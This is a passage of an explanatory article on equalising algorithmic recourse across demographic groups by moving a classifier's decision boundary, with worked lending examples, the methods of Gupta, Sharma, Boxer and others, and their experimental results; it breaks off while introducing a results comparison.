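# Equalising recourse across groups by moving a classifier's decision boundary, and how it can reward applicants for worsening their features

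## What is recourse, and what does it mean to equalise it across groups?

Lenders, employers, insurers and public agencies use classifiers, models that sort people into two classes, to help decide whom to accept. A person whom the classifier rejects can often win acceptance later by changing something in their file, for example by paying down a card, saving more or asking for a smaller loan. Machine learning researchers call this *recourse*. The change needed can be larger on average for one demographic group than for another, and since 2019 researchers have proposed ways to train or adjust classifiers so that the averages match. These methods move the decision boundary, the line between acceptance and rejection. Applicants change their files in response to the boundary, and when the lender retrains the classifier on their new data, the boundary can tilt or even reverse, until an applicant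 gains by running down savings or letting a credit score fall.

### The boundary and the distance to it

A hypothetical lender knows two *features* of each applicant, savings and credit score, both measured in standard deviations above or below the average. It uses records of whether past borrowers repaid to train a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. In this example, the trained classifier accepts an applicant if 3 × savings + 4 × credit score is at least 5. On a chart with savings on one axis and credit score on the other, the points where the sum equals 5 form a straight line, the *decision boundary*. The classifier accepts applicants on or above the line and rejects the rest. With more features, the boundary is a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart, and with a non-linear classifier it can be curved.

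An applicant who is average in both respects has a sum of 0, so the lender rejects her. She could cross the boundary by raising her credit score alone by 1.25 standard deviations, or her savings alone by 1.67. The shortest straight-line route raises her savings by 0.6 and her credit score by 0.8. For any linear classifier, the length of this route equals the shortfall divided by the length of the weight vector, here 5/√(3² + 4²) = 1.

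Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) formalised recourse in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*. They define it as a person's ability to change a fixed model's decision by altering *actionable* features, meaning those the person can change. Income is actionable, age is not, and a doctorate is actionable in one direction only, because a person can earn one but not undo it. For each rejected person, they search the permitted changes for the one that flips the decision with the least effort. That effort is the *recourse cost*. If no permitted change flips the decision, the person has no recourse.

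Effort, such as the overtime behind a larger savings balance, is hard to observe. Distance is used instead because anyone with the model and the features can compute it for every applicant, and because a bigger required change usually means more work. Comparing changes in different features requires an exchange rate between them, and the choice of rate can alter which change is recommended. In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) imagine a university that admits students on a sum of test score and grade average, and assume that a gain of 0.1 in grades is as hard as a gain of 10 points in the test. A student with a grade average of 3.0 and a test score of 1200 can qualify by adding 300 points to the test or 0.6 to the grades. In test-point units, these changes are 300 and 60, so improving grades is easier. (The paper prints 600 for the grades,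 an arithmetic slip, and so recommends the test.)

Ustun and colleagues prefer to measure cost in percentiles, so a cost of 0.25 means the person must move at least one feature past a quarter of the population. This measure doesn't depend on units, but it treats a one-percentile change as equally hard for every feature unless an expert supplies different weights. Any measure that is the same for everyone also misses differences between people. Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* that equal distances can require unequal effort if one group more often has to change the feature that is harder to move. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) includes a case study on partly synthetic loan data in which making the features people could easily change differ by race was enough to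 produce gaps in cost.

Measured gaps in recourse between groups can be large. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on applicants of all ages and another on data without anyone under 35, and set both to approve 10 per cent of people. The median young adult had to shift a feature by at least 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second. They also compared men and women in a German credit dataset who had the same true outcome and similar predicted risk, and found that the difficulty of recourse differed by gender even though the model never used gender. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) reported worse recourse for women than for men on every measure across 4,142 candidate solutions. Such gaps can arise even when the lender doesn't mean to discriminate. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026)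 traces them to the way a learned boundary falls across groups whose features have different distributions.

### The equal recourse criterion

Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse Across Groups*, turned the observation into a training target. They measure each rejected person's distance to the nearest accepted point and average it within each group. The *recourse gap* is the absolute difference between two groups' averages. Their stated problem is to find the classifier with the smallest prediction loss among those whose gap is within a chosen tolerance. *Equal recourse* strictly means a gap of zero.

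The averages include only rejected applicants, since accepted applicants need no recourse. They do not take into account the share of each group that the lender rejects. Gupta and colleagues also leave out the list of permitted actions that Ustun and colleagues use, because they want to compare groups rather than advise individuals. Their formula allows a separate weight for each feature, but their experiments set every weight to 1, so effort there is unweighted distance. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, note that other researchers have since proposed different group criteria, for instance counting only the extra effort needed to make the advice realistic, or steering people towards successful members of their own group.

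The gap in recourse between groups depends on the easiest route to approval available to each group's members, and only a different boundary changes that. Gupta and colleagues considered having the lender leave the model alone and give advice that takes equal effort on average across groups, but rejected this. Equal advice might mean giving some people a harder plan than they need, and nothing stops them from finding the easier one.

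### The case for equalising, and the "lower bar" objection

The ethical argument for recourse begins with agency. Gupta and colleagues hold that a decision based on things a person cannot realistically change, such as race or gender, is unjust because it denies that person control over the outcome. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add that each step in a person's plans often depends on the one before. A loan buys a car, the car makes a better job possible, and the job supports a family. Being refused the loan disrupts every later step, and someone who cannot count on being able to reverse such refusals has little reason to plan far ahead. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano therefore consider recourse valuable even to people who never have to use it.

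This argument shows that everyone should have some recourse, but not that the group averages should be equal, since one could accept it and ask instead for a ceiling on what any single person must do. Gupta and colleagues go further because they worry about token recourse. If a lender tells rejected applicants from one group to take an inexpensive course in money management and those from another to double their net worth, both groups have recourse on paper, but the second is shut out in practice. Bell and colleagues give a milder case, in which two students apply to a gifted programme. Because of their different social backgrounds, Anne starts just below the cut-off and Dawn far below it. Both improve a great deal. Anne gets in at her next attempt, while Dawn applies three more times, with a better score each time, and still does not get in.

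One objection is that equalising recourse "lowers the bar for the disadvantaged". Gupta and colleagues reply that this assumes the bar was set correctly, when its position may itself be evidence of structural disadvantage. The reply is strong where the training data reflect past exclusion, as with the credit model whose training data included no young borrowers. It is weaker where the boundary predicts repayment well, because a lender that relaxes such a boundary will approve some people who then default. Ustun and colleagues raise the related concern that helping a likely defaulter get approved can harm that person, unless the change that wins approval also improves their ability to repay. Gupta and colleagues claim only that equalising recourse, where appropriate, addresses one specific kind of unfairness, not that recourse belongs everywhere.

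### Fair decisions with unequal recourse

Most work on algorithmic fairness compares decisions, checking whether groups have the same acceptance rate or whether the classifier makes the same kinds of error about each. A lender can pass these tests and still leave a recourse gap. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an example where the only feature is income, centred at zero. Income is normally distributed in both groups, with variance 1 in one and 4 in the other. The lender approves a credit card for anyone above zero, and this rule is always right about who merits approval.

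Half of each group gets the card and the classifier makes no mistakes about either group, so it passes the usual fairness tests. But the rejected half of the first group is on average 0.80 below the boundary, and the rejected half of the second is 1.60 below it. (The mean shortfall is the standard deviation times √(2/π).) Rejected members of the more spread-out group therefore need, on average, twice the rise in income. The example also meets a stricter standard called counterfactual fairness, under which the decision must be the same as it would have been had the person belonged to the other group. Switching group doubles or halves the distance of a person's income from the midpoint but never moves it across zero, so the decision stays the same and only the change in income needed to reverse it differs.

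Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider that gap unjust because people in one group must work harder than similar people in the other to reach the same goal. Bell and colleagues are more cautious and allow that the difference may be appropriate in some settings. The average effort recourse takes can also be equal across groups even when the lender rejects far more of one group than of the other.

Data from real people show a similar pattern, though less clearly. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, applied three standard techniques for fairer predictions to five datasets, four on credit and one on income. Reweighting the training examples made a linear model of home-equity borrowers accept good borrowers from each group at exactly the same rate. Across the datasets, however, reweighting raised the average extra distance facing the disadvantaged group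 from 0.0076 to 0.0121, both small values on a scale from 0 to 1. Another technique, which resamples applicants near the boundary, made acceptance rates more equal on the hardest datasets and reduced two other measures of the recourse gap, but the differences between techniques on those two measures were not statistically significant.

In *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) found a sharper conflict in US census data. When they adjusted a classifier to accept qualified people of each race at the same rate, the average recourse cost for qualified people in the worst-off group rose from 6.25 to 11.20 with one method of generating advice, and rose much less with two others.

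### Two groups and one cut-off

To illustrate the recourse gap, suppose a lender gives each applicant a single score. The scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both groups, but the mean is 0 in group A and 1 in group B. The lender accepts everyone who scores 0.5 or above, regardless of group, so it rejects 69 per cent of A and 31 per cent of B.

For a group with mean μ and a cut-off t, rejected applicants' average distance from the boundary is (t − μ) + φ(t − μ)/Φ(t − μ), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left. This distance is 0.5 + 0.352/0.691, or 1.009, for A and −0.5 + 0.352/0.309, or 0.641, for B. The recourse gap is the difference between these averages, 0.368.

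That gap is much smaller than the one-point difference between the two means, because the averages cover only rejected applicants, and the members of B who pull its mean up to 1 are mostly accepted. The gap also depends on how strict the lender is, growing to 0.630 with a shared cut-off of 1.5 and shrinking to 0.152 with one of −1. No shared cut-off closes it, because at any cut-off the rejected members of A are further from it on average than those of B.

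A lender that wants to close the gap has to change something else, during training or after it. *In-processing* enforces the criterion during training. Gupta and colleagues do this by adding a penalty on the recourse gap to the usual penalty on errors. *Post-processing* adjusts the thresholds or decisions of a trained classifier, for example by giving each group its own cut-off. In either case the boundary seldom stays fixed for long, because lenders *refit* the classifier, training it again on newer data that include applicants who changed their features in response to the old boundary. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe how this can affect a student who learns the grade cut-off for a computer science degree, spends a year retaking classes to reach it, and returns to find that the cut-off has risen.

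## How do the methods move the boundary?

Gupta and colleagues reject leaving the classifier unchanged and giving both groups equally demanding advice, because people can ignore a plan that is harder than they need. In the two-group example, the lender would have to ask rejected members of B to gain 0.368 more than necessary, but they could stop as soon as they crossed the real cut-off.

The argument assumes the applicant can find out where the cut-off is. If the lender keeps its model secret, padded advice might work, but only because some people do more than the lender's rule requires. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the boundary has to move, so that the easiest routes to approval take the same effort on average in each group. They describe one method for classifiers whose formula is known and one for black boxes. Others have since built the idea into neural networks, and a lender can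 also keep its trained model and give each group its own cut-off.

### A support vector machine with a charge on the gap

A *support vector machine* is trained to find the boundary with the widest margin, which is the widest strip between the two classes that contains no training examples. Each past borrower i has features xᵢ and a label yᵢ, which is +1 if they repaid and −1 if they did not. The classifier accepts anyone for whom w·x + b is at least 0, where w is the vector of feature weights and b is a constant. (The lender that accepts applicants when 3 × savings + 4 × credit score is at least 5 has w = (3, 4) and b = −5.) Ordinary training minimises ½‖w‖² + νΣεᵢ. A smaller ‖w‖ means a wider margin, εᵢ measures how far borrower i falls inside the margin or on the wrong side, and ν sets how much these violations count.

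Gupta and colleagues add one term and one constraint:

minimise ½‖w‖² + λE + νΣεᵢ

subject to −E ≤ u ≤ E, and yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − εᵢ and εᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

Here u is the average recourse cost in one group minus the average in the other, and E is a bound on its size. The new term adds λ times E to the quantity being minimised, so at the optimum E equals the size of the recourse gap. With λ = 0 the result is an ordinary support vector machine. As λ grows, training allows a smaller margin and more errors to narrow the gap. Gupta and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 100 and kept the one that gave the smallest gap in cross-validation, which holds out each slice of the training data in turn.

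The method uses a *cost matrix* C to represent how hard each feature is to change. C is diagonal, with one entry per feature, and the distance formula uses Cx in place of x, giving (w·Cx + b)/‖w‖. This mismeasures effort because it rescales the applicant's position instead of the change she has to make. For example, the applicant who is average on both features is at distance 1 from the boundary. Her features are both 0, so Cx is 0 whatever the entries of C, and her distance stays at 1 even if both features become twice as hard to change, when her effort should double to 2. Dividing the shortfall by the length of C⁻¹w would give the right answer. The published experiments weren't affected, because every diagonal entry of C was 1 and the two formulas then agree.

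### Why the boundary tilts

If the classifier is linear and the list of rejected applicants is fixed, one can work out exactly which movements of the boundary shrink the gap between groups. The average distance of a group's rejected members from the boundary equals the distance of their average point, so the gap depends only on the two groups' average points. Suppose A's rejected members average −1 on savings and 0 on credit score, while B's average 0 on both. Under the lender's rule, A's point is 1.6 from the boundary and B's is 1. If the lender lowers the required sum from 5 to 4, both distances fall by 0.2 and the gap stays at 0.6. To shrink the gap, the lender has to give less weight to savings, where A's rejected members have a lower average than B's.

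| Rule for acceptance | Distance, A | Distance, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × savings + 4 × credit score ≥ 5 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 × savings + 4 × credit score ≥ 5 | 1.52 | 1.17 | 0.35 |
| 4 × credit score ≥ 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |

On a chart with savings along the bottom, the boundary rotates from a downward slope to horizontal. It is then parallel to the line between the two average points, which is the condition for a gap of zero. B's rejected members end up further from acceptance than before. If A's rejected members also had a lower average credit score than B's, a parallel boundary would need a negative weight on one of the two features.

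The boundary of a support vector machine moves in the same way. In the ordinary version, the vector of feature weights, w, is a weighted sum of the training examples. The recourse term adds one artificial example, which Gupta and colleagues call a pseudo recourse point. Its coordinates are essentially the difference between the averages of the two groups' rejected members. Training can add or subtract up to λ times that difference, so λ limits how far the term can change the feature weights. When Gupta and colleagues raised λ on a small synthetic dataset, the straight boundary tilted towards the group whose rejected members had been further away.

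Because the tilt depends on averages, a few outliers can change it. In *Equal Improvability*, Guldogan, Zeng and colleagues (2022) added a distant cluster of outliers, 5 per cent of the data, to one of two synthetic groups. This rotated the best straight boundary for equal recourse a long way.

The method also handles curved boundaries through a *kernel*, a function that compares applicants as if they lay in a space with extra, derived features. A straight boundary in that space can be curved in the original one. In Gupta and colleagues' second synthetic example, the margin at first wrapped around the accepted class alone. With a larger λ, it developed two lobes, one around each group of rejected applicants. But the method measures distance in the derived space, where equal average distances needn't mean equal changes in savings or credit score.

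### Why training takes several rounds

The list of rejected applicants depends on the classifier that training is supposed to produce. Someone with savings of 3 and a credit score of −0.5 has a sum of 7 under the lender's original rule and gets the loan, but is rejected under the rule that uses only credit score. Someone with savings of −2 and a credit score of 1.5 is rejected under the original rule and gets the loan under the other. Each applicant who changes sides alters the averages that the tilt was meant to equalise.

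Gupta and colleagues deal with this by alternating between training the classifier and updating the list of applicants it rejects. They first train an ordinary support vector machine, with λ = 0, and note whom it rejects. They then hold that list fixed and train again with the penalty on the gap. The new classifier gives a new list, and they repeat the process. The training problem in each round is a *quadratic program*, a standard type that existing software can solve. The algorithm is designed to stop when the decisions no longer change, and in the experiments it ran for ten rounds. It may never settle, because an applicant near the boundary can switch sides in every round.

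To keep each round simple, Gupta and colleagues also leave out the division by ‖w‖, so they measure the gap in units of the margin. This makes u a linear function of w and b. It also lets training reduce u without moving the boundary, because halving both w and b halves u but leaves the boundary where it was. The penalty for margin violations limits how far training can do this.

The training formula, as printed, also departs from the definition of equal recourse by dividing the summed distances of a group's rejected members by the size of the whole group, not by the number rejected. The result is the average distance of the rejected members multiplied by the group's rejection rate. In the two-group example with a cut-off of 0.5, this gives 0.698 for A and 0.198 for B, a gap of 0.5, whereas the definition gives a gap of 0.368. Barrainkua and colleagues later argued for this kind of average,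 because a group whose members are rejected more often bears more of the total effort even when each rejected person's effort is the same. The printed formula may therefore be the better measure, even if the departure was a mistake.

Equalising recourse takes repeated rounds of optimisation because it counts only rejected applicants, and moving the boundary changes who is rejected. An earlier method, from *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017), avoids this problem by including everyone. Zafar and colleagues wanted groups to have similar acceptance rates, which are awkward to optimise because they don't change until someone crosses the boundary. They therefore constrained the covariance between group membership and signed distance to the boundary, which is positive for accepted people and negative for rejected ones. With z equal to 1 for one group and 0 for the other,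 they required the average of (zᵢ − z̄) × distanceᵢ over all applicants to lie between −c and c. A single optimisation is enough because the average covers the same people wherever the boundary is.

### Reweighting the examples for a black box

The support vector machine method needs a formula for the distance to the boundary. Random forests and similar models have no usable formula, so Gupta and colleagues estimate the distance with LIME, a tool for explaining individual predictions. LIME generates artificial applicants, classifies them with the black-box model, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to artificial applicants near the person in question. The linear model uses only the ten most important features. Its boundary is a straight line or plane, and the person's distance to it serves as the estimate. Gupta and colleagues repeat this with five sets of artificial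 applicants and average the estimates from the two sets on which the linear model best matches the black box.

They cannot add a charge to the training of a model whose workings they don't know, but many such models accept a weight for each training example. Everyone the model accepts keeps a weight of 1. For a rejected applicant, the formula is

weight = smallest distance among all rejected applicants / this applicant's distance

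Three rejected applicants at distances 1, 2 and 4 from the boundary get weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The lender then retrains the model once with these weights. Errors on distant applicants now add less to the training loss, so the boundary can move towards them, while examples with larger weights keep it in place elsewhere.

The formula does not use group membership. The group with the larger average distance tends to get lower weights because more of its rejected members are far away, but an equally distant member of the other group gets the same weight. The method also has no equivalent of λ and does not check whether the gap has closed, so a single retraining can fall short of equality or overshoot it. The weights also depend heavily on the rejected applicant nearest the boundary. Adding a fourth person at a distance of 0.1 reduces the other three weights to 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. The retrained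 model then learns mostly from the accepted examples and could reject hardly anyone.

Another difficulty is that the weights depend on whom the model rejects, not on who would repay. Lowering the weight of a rejected defaulter has the intended effect of reducing the penalty for accepting similar applicants. But if the rejected applicant did repay, a lower weight reduces the penalty for continuing to reject similar applicants.

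Barrainkua and colleagues' method, MISOB, gives the most weight to the qualified applicants with the furthest to go, whereas Gupta and colleagues' formula gives the furthest applicants the least. Unqualified applicants keep a weight of 1, and each qualified applicant gets a weight of 1 + αN × (own recourse cost)/(total cost of all qualified applicants), where N is the number of training examples and α sets the strength. If the three applicants at distances 1, 2 and 4 were all qualified and made up the whole dataset, their weights would be 1.13, 1.26 and 1.51 with α = 0.3, the value in the main experiments. MISOB repeats the retraining several times and, like the black-box method, doesn't use group membership. The aim is to lower the cost for qualified people in every group, not to equalise the groups' averages.

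Reweighting moves the boundary only indirectly, and it isn't always clear where the boundary will go. When Cavus and Yardimci reweighted examples by group and outcome, the recourse gap widened. They suspect that the boundary moved to feature values that few disadvantaged applicants have, but they did not measure the boundary itself.

### A neural network with a distance term

Sharma, Gee and colleagues (2020), in *FaiR-N*, put the gap directly into the training of a neural network. They minimise the sum

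prediction loss + λ₁ × recourse gap + λ₂ / average distance of all applicants

The prediction loss is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the true outcome. In the recourse gap, each rejected person counts as their estimated distance to the boundary and each accepted person counts as 0, so the averages again cover whole groups. If every rejected person counted as 1 instead, the term would be the difference in rejection rates. Sharma and colleagues therefore describe their measure as a graded version of demographic parity, the criterion that groups have equal acceptance rates. The same approach applies to each subgroup when there are more than two groups, such as each combination of race and gender.

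The last term rewards a large average distance between applicants and the boundary, so that small changes to someone's data don't flip the decision. Engineers call this *adversarial robustness*. It works against recourse, because rejected applicants have further to go to reach a more distant boundary. Sharma and colleagues report that the two terms conflict in practice and choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to balance them.

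Computing the exact distance to a neural network's boundary is rarely feasible. The network produces two raw scores, or *logits*, one for rejection and one for acceptance, and turns them into probabilities. Sharma and colleagues use the difference between the logits as the distance. It is 0 where the network gives even odds, 1.39 where it gives a 20 per cent probability of acceptance, and 2.20 where it gives 10 per cent. An older estimate divides the difference in probabilities by how steeply that difference changes with the features. Training with this estimate requires second derivatives, and a two-layer network took 472 seconds to train with it, compared with 324 seconds with the logit difference.

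The logit difference D is faster to compute, but it ignores steepness, the rate s at which D changes with distance. Sharma and colleagues prove that the older estimate equals sinh(D)/s. Close to the boundary, sinh(D) is almost the same as D, and they take s to be about 1 there. But s can vary between regions. Two applicants with a logit difference of 2 are about 2 units from the boundary if s is 1 throughout, and only half a unit away if s is 4. If one group is mostly in steep regions and the other in shallow ones, their distances will differ even when their logit differences are equal. Sharma and colleagues checked for this on a dataset of US incomes by measuring distances in the original features, and found that the gap had narrowed by that measure too.

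The network can reduce the gap in two ways. It can move the boundary towards the rejected members of the disadvantaged group, which may get some of them accepted, including some who will default. Or it can move the boundary away from the advantaged group, which leaves that group's rejected members further from acceptance and causes some of its accepted members to be rejected. The loss does not distinguish between the two. Barrainkua and colleagues object to any criterion based on gaps because a lender can satisfy it by making one group worse off and helping nobody.

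The fairness term also falls to zero if the network accepts everyone, because there are no rejected applicants whose distance to the boundary can be measured. Sharma and colleagues found that too large a λ₁ does push everyone to the accepted side, which reduces accuracy. A network could also lower the fairness term by shrinking all its logits without moving the boundary, much as the support vector machine can shrink w and b, but the robustness term penalises this.

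*Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations* (2024) also uses logit differences, but changes the training data instead of the loss. The method compares the two groups' highest recourse costs and estimates how much each training example contributes to the difference. The examples that widen this difference most are candidates for inspection and possible removal, after which the lender retrains the classifier.

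### A separate cut-off for each group

With post-processing, the lender keeps the trained model's scores and changes only the cut-offs. In the two-group example, it could set each group's cut-off at that group's mean score, which is 0 for A and 1 for B. Rejected applicants' average distance to their cut-off is then φ(0)/Φ(0) = 0.399/0.5 = 0.798 in both groups, so the recourse gap is zero.

Many other pairs work equally well:

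| Cut-off, A | Cut-off, B | Rejected, A | Rejected, B | Average distance, A | Average distance, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 1.009 | 0.641 | 0.368 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 31% | 31% | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 69% | 69% | 1.009 | 1.009 | 0 |

Equal recourse alone gives no reason to choose among the last three rows. Cut-offs of −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B help A without affecting B, while cut-offs of 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B harm B without affecting A. If the groups are the same size, cut-offs of 0 for A and 1 for B keep the number of loans unchanged, but 19 per cent of A gain approval and 19 per cent of B lose it. A member of B with a score of 0.9 is now turned down, while a member of A with a score of 0.1 gets a loan.

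In all three rows the cut-offs are exactly as far apart as the group means, and a lemma by Guldogan and colleagues explains why this works. Their criterion, *equal improvability*, requires that the same share of each group's rejected members could be accepted with a fixed amount of effort. With the shared cut-off of 0.5 and an effort of half a point, 28 per cent of A's rejected members and 49 per cent of B's could be accepted. With cut-offs of 0 and 1, 38 per cent could be accepted in both groups.

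By the lemma, if scores are normally distributed with the same variance in both groups, cut-offs that satisfy equal improvability also satisfy equal recourse. The proof shows that the share who would remain rejected after the effort rises steadily as a group's cut-off rises relative to its mean. The shares can therefore match only if both cut-offs are the same distance from their group means. The average recourse cost depends only on that distance and the common variance, so it must match too. The converse also holds, because the average cost rises steadily with the cut-off.

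That last fact is also why no shared cut-off closes the gap, since any single cut-off is one point higher relative to A's mean than to B's. Lowering the cut-off shrinks the gap, to 0.057 at −3 and 0.028 at −5, but at −3 the lender already accepts 99.9 per cent of A. The gap approaches zero only as the lender approaches accepting everyone. As the cut-off rises without limit, the gap approaches the full one-point difference between the means.

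When groups differ in variance, equalising recourse can turn equal acceptance rates into very different ones. In an example from von Kügelgen and colleagues, both groups have a mean income of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. A cut-off of 0 rejects half of each group. To equalise recourse, the lender could keep the first group's cut-off at 0 and lower the second's to about −3.57, which would reject fewer than 4 per cent of the second group. Alternatively, it could keep the second group's cut-off at 0 and raise the first's to about 1.44, which would reject 93 per cent of the first group.

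A lender will usually want to limit the loss of accuracy. In their simulations, Guldogan and colleagues do this by choosing the pair of cut-offs that minimises the recourse gap while keeping the error rate below 10 per cent. Suppose the groups in the two-group example are the same size, and that everyone who scores 0.5 or more would repay and nobody else would. Cut-offs of 0 and 1 misclassify 19 per cent of applicants, which exceeds the cap. The best permitted choice leaves B's cut-off at 0.5 and lowers A's to about −0.02. This reduces the gap from 0.368 to 0.149, and the lender makes bad loans to a fifth of group A.

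*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a similar drawback in medicine. In its example, doctors should screen anyone whose risk of diabetes is above 1.5 per cent. Screening every racial group at the same rate requires a different threshold for each, so some people at higher risk miss a useful test and some at lower risk get one they don't need. This harms some members of every group. The comparison is close because, when scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the cut-offs that equalise recourse also equalise acceptance rates. It applies only to the extent that a given score means the same thing in both groups. If past exclusion has pushed A's scores below its members' true ability to repay, a lower cut-off for A may correct an error.

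Separate cut-offs keep the feature weights the same, so a change that used to raise an applicant's score still does. The support vector machine, the reweighted black box and the neural network can alter the weights. But separate cut-offs require the lender to use group membership in each decision. Zafar and colleagues point out that this is *disparate treatment*, which anti-discrimination laws in many countries restrict. They designed their own method to use group membership only in training, and the support vector machine and the neural network can also do this.

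## How much fairness do the methods gain, and what does the measure miss?

Gupta and colleagues tested the support vector machine and the black-box method on four datasets:

| Dataset | Outcome to predict | People sampled | Features | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Good or bad credit risk | 1,000 | 59 | Women and men |
| Credit card | Default on a future payment | 5,000 | 13 | Married people and everyone else |
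| ProPublica | New crime within two years | 1,000 | 402 | Women and men |
| Give Me Some Credit | Financial distress within two years | 1,000 | 10 | Under-35s and everyone else |

In each run they trained the classifier on 80 per cent of the sample and tested it on the other 20 per cent. They tried a linear version, with a straight boundary, and a version with a polynomial kernel, which allows a curved one. These are the percentages by which the penalty reduced the average recourse gap:

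| Dataset | Linear, training | Linear, test | Polynomial, training | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 80% | 0% | 91% | 23% |
| Credit card | 52% | 29% | 51% | 50% |
| ProPublica | 84% | 16% | 99% | 23% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 90% | 9% | 100% | 55% |

Accuracy fell by no more than 1 per cent and sometimes rose slightly.

### Why the test results are weaker

The test figures are a better guide than the training figures to what would happen to a lender's next applicants, because they cover people whose records the method did not use to place the boundary. On the German data, the linear method removed four-fifths of the gap in training and, on average, none of it in the test.

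The likely reason is overfitting. The penalty acts on the average positions of two groups of rejected people in the training sample. Those averages differ partly because the groups differ and partly because of who happened to be sampled. The boundary tilts to cancel both parts of the difference, but only the first carries over to new applicants. On the credit card data, which have five times as many people as the others, the polynomial version did almost as well in the test as in training. That fits this explanation, although the linear version still lost nearly half of its gain.

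The gap is also hard to measure on small test sets, and the German ones had only 200 people each. Suppose a classifier rejects 20 women and 40 men from one of these sets, and their distances from the boundary have a standard deviation of 0.6. Even if the true gap were zero, the measured gap would average about 0.13, because it is an absolute value and chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. This could partly hide a real improvement. Gupta and colleagues point out that the gap on the German test data shrank in more than half of the runs, and that outliers kept the mean from falling.

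The polynomial version did better than the linear one in all four tests. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because a curved boundary can be adjusted in more ways. However, the polynomial version measures distances in the kernel's derived space, so its reductions in the recourse gap may not carry over in full to applicants' actual features.

The black-box experiments used 1,000 people from each dataset and three types of model: random forests, logistic regression and AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers. The reductions on test data ranged from 14 per cent, for AdaBoost on Give Me Some Credit, to 100 per cent, for logistic regression on the same dataset and on the credit card data. In eight of the twelve combinations of dataset and model, the reduction was larger on test data than on training data. For logistic regression on Give Me Some Credit, it was 20 per cent on training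 data and 100 per cent on test data.

This method doesn't fit the gap directly, so it is less likely to overfit. Still, there is no obvious reason for it to work five times as well on people it has never seen. The difference is probably noise, or the reweighted model may have rejected so few people in the test set that there was hardly any gap left to measure. Gupta and colleagues report each model's accuracy but not its rejection rate, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. Accuracy fell by up to about 7 points, which for a model that was right about 80 people in 100 would mean 27 mistakes instead of 20.

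### Larger samples and neural networks

Sharma and colleagues got stronger test results with their neural network. They report a fairness index equal to e^(−gap), which is 1 when there is no gap. The gaps below are approximate because they are converted from the average index over five runs.

| Dataset | Groups compared | People in training | Gap, ordinary network | Gap, fair network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, fair |
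|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US incomes | Women and men | 32,559 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 82.1% | 80.8% |
| Medical visits | White and non-white people | 7,910 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 84.8% | 83.8% |
| German credit | People up to 25 and over 25 | 800 | 0.061 | 0.055 | 76.7% | 75.0% |

On the two larger datasets, the gap in recourse between groups fell by about 95 and 85 per cent for people outside the training data, while accuracy fell by about one point. On the German data, the gap was small to begin with, and the improvement was far smaller than the variation between runs.

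These gaps are in logits. When Sharma and colleagues measured distances in the original features of the income data, the gap between women and men fell from 0.68 to 0.06.

The network's error rates for the two groups also became more similar. The gap between women and men in the share of high earners it classified correctly fell from 40 percentage points to 5. Moving the boundary towards the disadvantaged group can correct some wrongful rejections, but Sharma and colleagues stress that a classifier can equalise the groups' distances from the boundary while still making more mistakes about one group.

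### Rejected people with no recourse

The average distance to the boundary is informative only if people can make the changes needed to cross it. *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles* (Boxer and Neill, 2025) restricts recourse to feasible changes and finds that some rejected people have none. It calls the share of rejected people who have a feasible change *coverage*. People without one have no recourse cost to average, so they drop out of the comparison that equal recourse makes.

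They illustrate the problem with simulated mortgage applicants. A classifier trained to equalise recourse costs left a gap of only 0.011 between men and women. But it rejected 90 per cent of creditworthy women and 70 per cent of creditworthy men, and it accepted 18 per cent of the men who were not creditworthy but none of the women who were not. Coverage was 24 points lower for women than for men among rejected applicants who were creditworthy, and 30 points lower among those who were not.

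Boxer and Neill's alternative gives every person a *burden* between 0 and 1. It is 0 for anyone the classifier accepts and 1 for a rejected person with no feasible change. For a rejected person whose cheapest feasible change costs c, it is

burden = (e^(c/λ) − 1) / (e^(c/λ) + 1)

The cost c is the average of the required changes over all the features a person can alter, with each change measured as a share of that feature's range. The experiments use λ = 0.1, so costs of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 give burdens of 0.24, 0.46 and 0.76.

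Training then minimises the sum of the classifier's error rates, the average burden, the average *excess burden*, and the difference in excess burden between groups. Excess burden is the amount by which someone's burden exceeds what it would have been had they belonged to the other group. Boxer and Neill need a causal model to estimate it, which is a set of equations for how each feature affects the others. The last term compares the groups separately for qualified and unqualified people, so that a classifier can't balance wrongly rejected members of one group against correctly rejected members of the other.

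The experiments compared this method with ordinary training and with training on Gupta and colleagues' criterion. They used the mortgage simulation, the German credit data, and records of Black and white law students, where the task was to predict above-average first-year results. The figures are averages over 50 random splits of each dataset, with 30 per cent held out for testing. The error column is the mean of the false positive and false negative rates, so random guessing would score 50 per cent.

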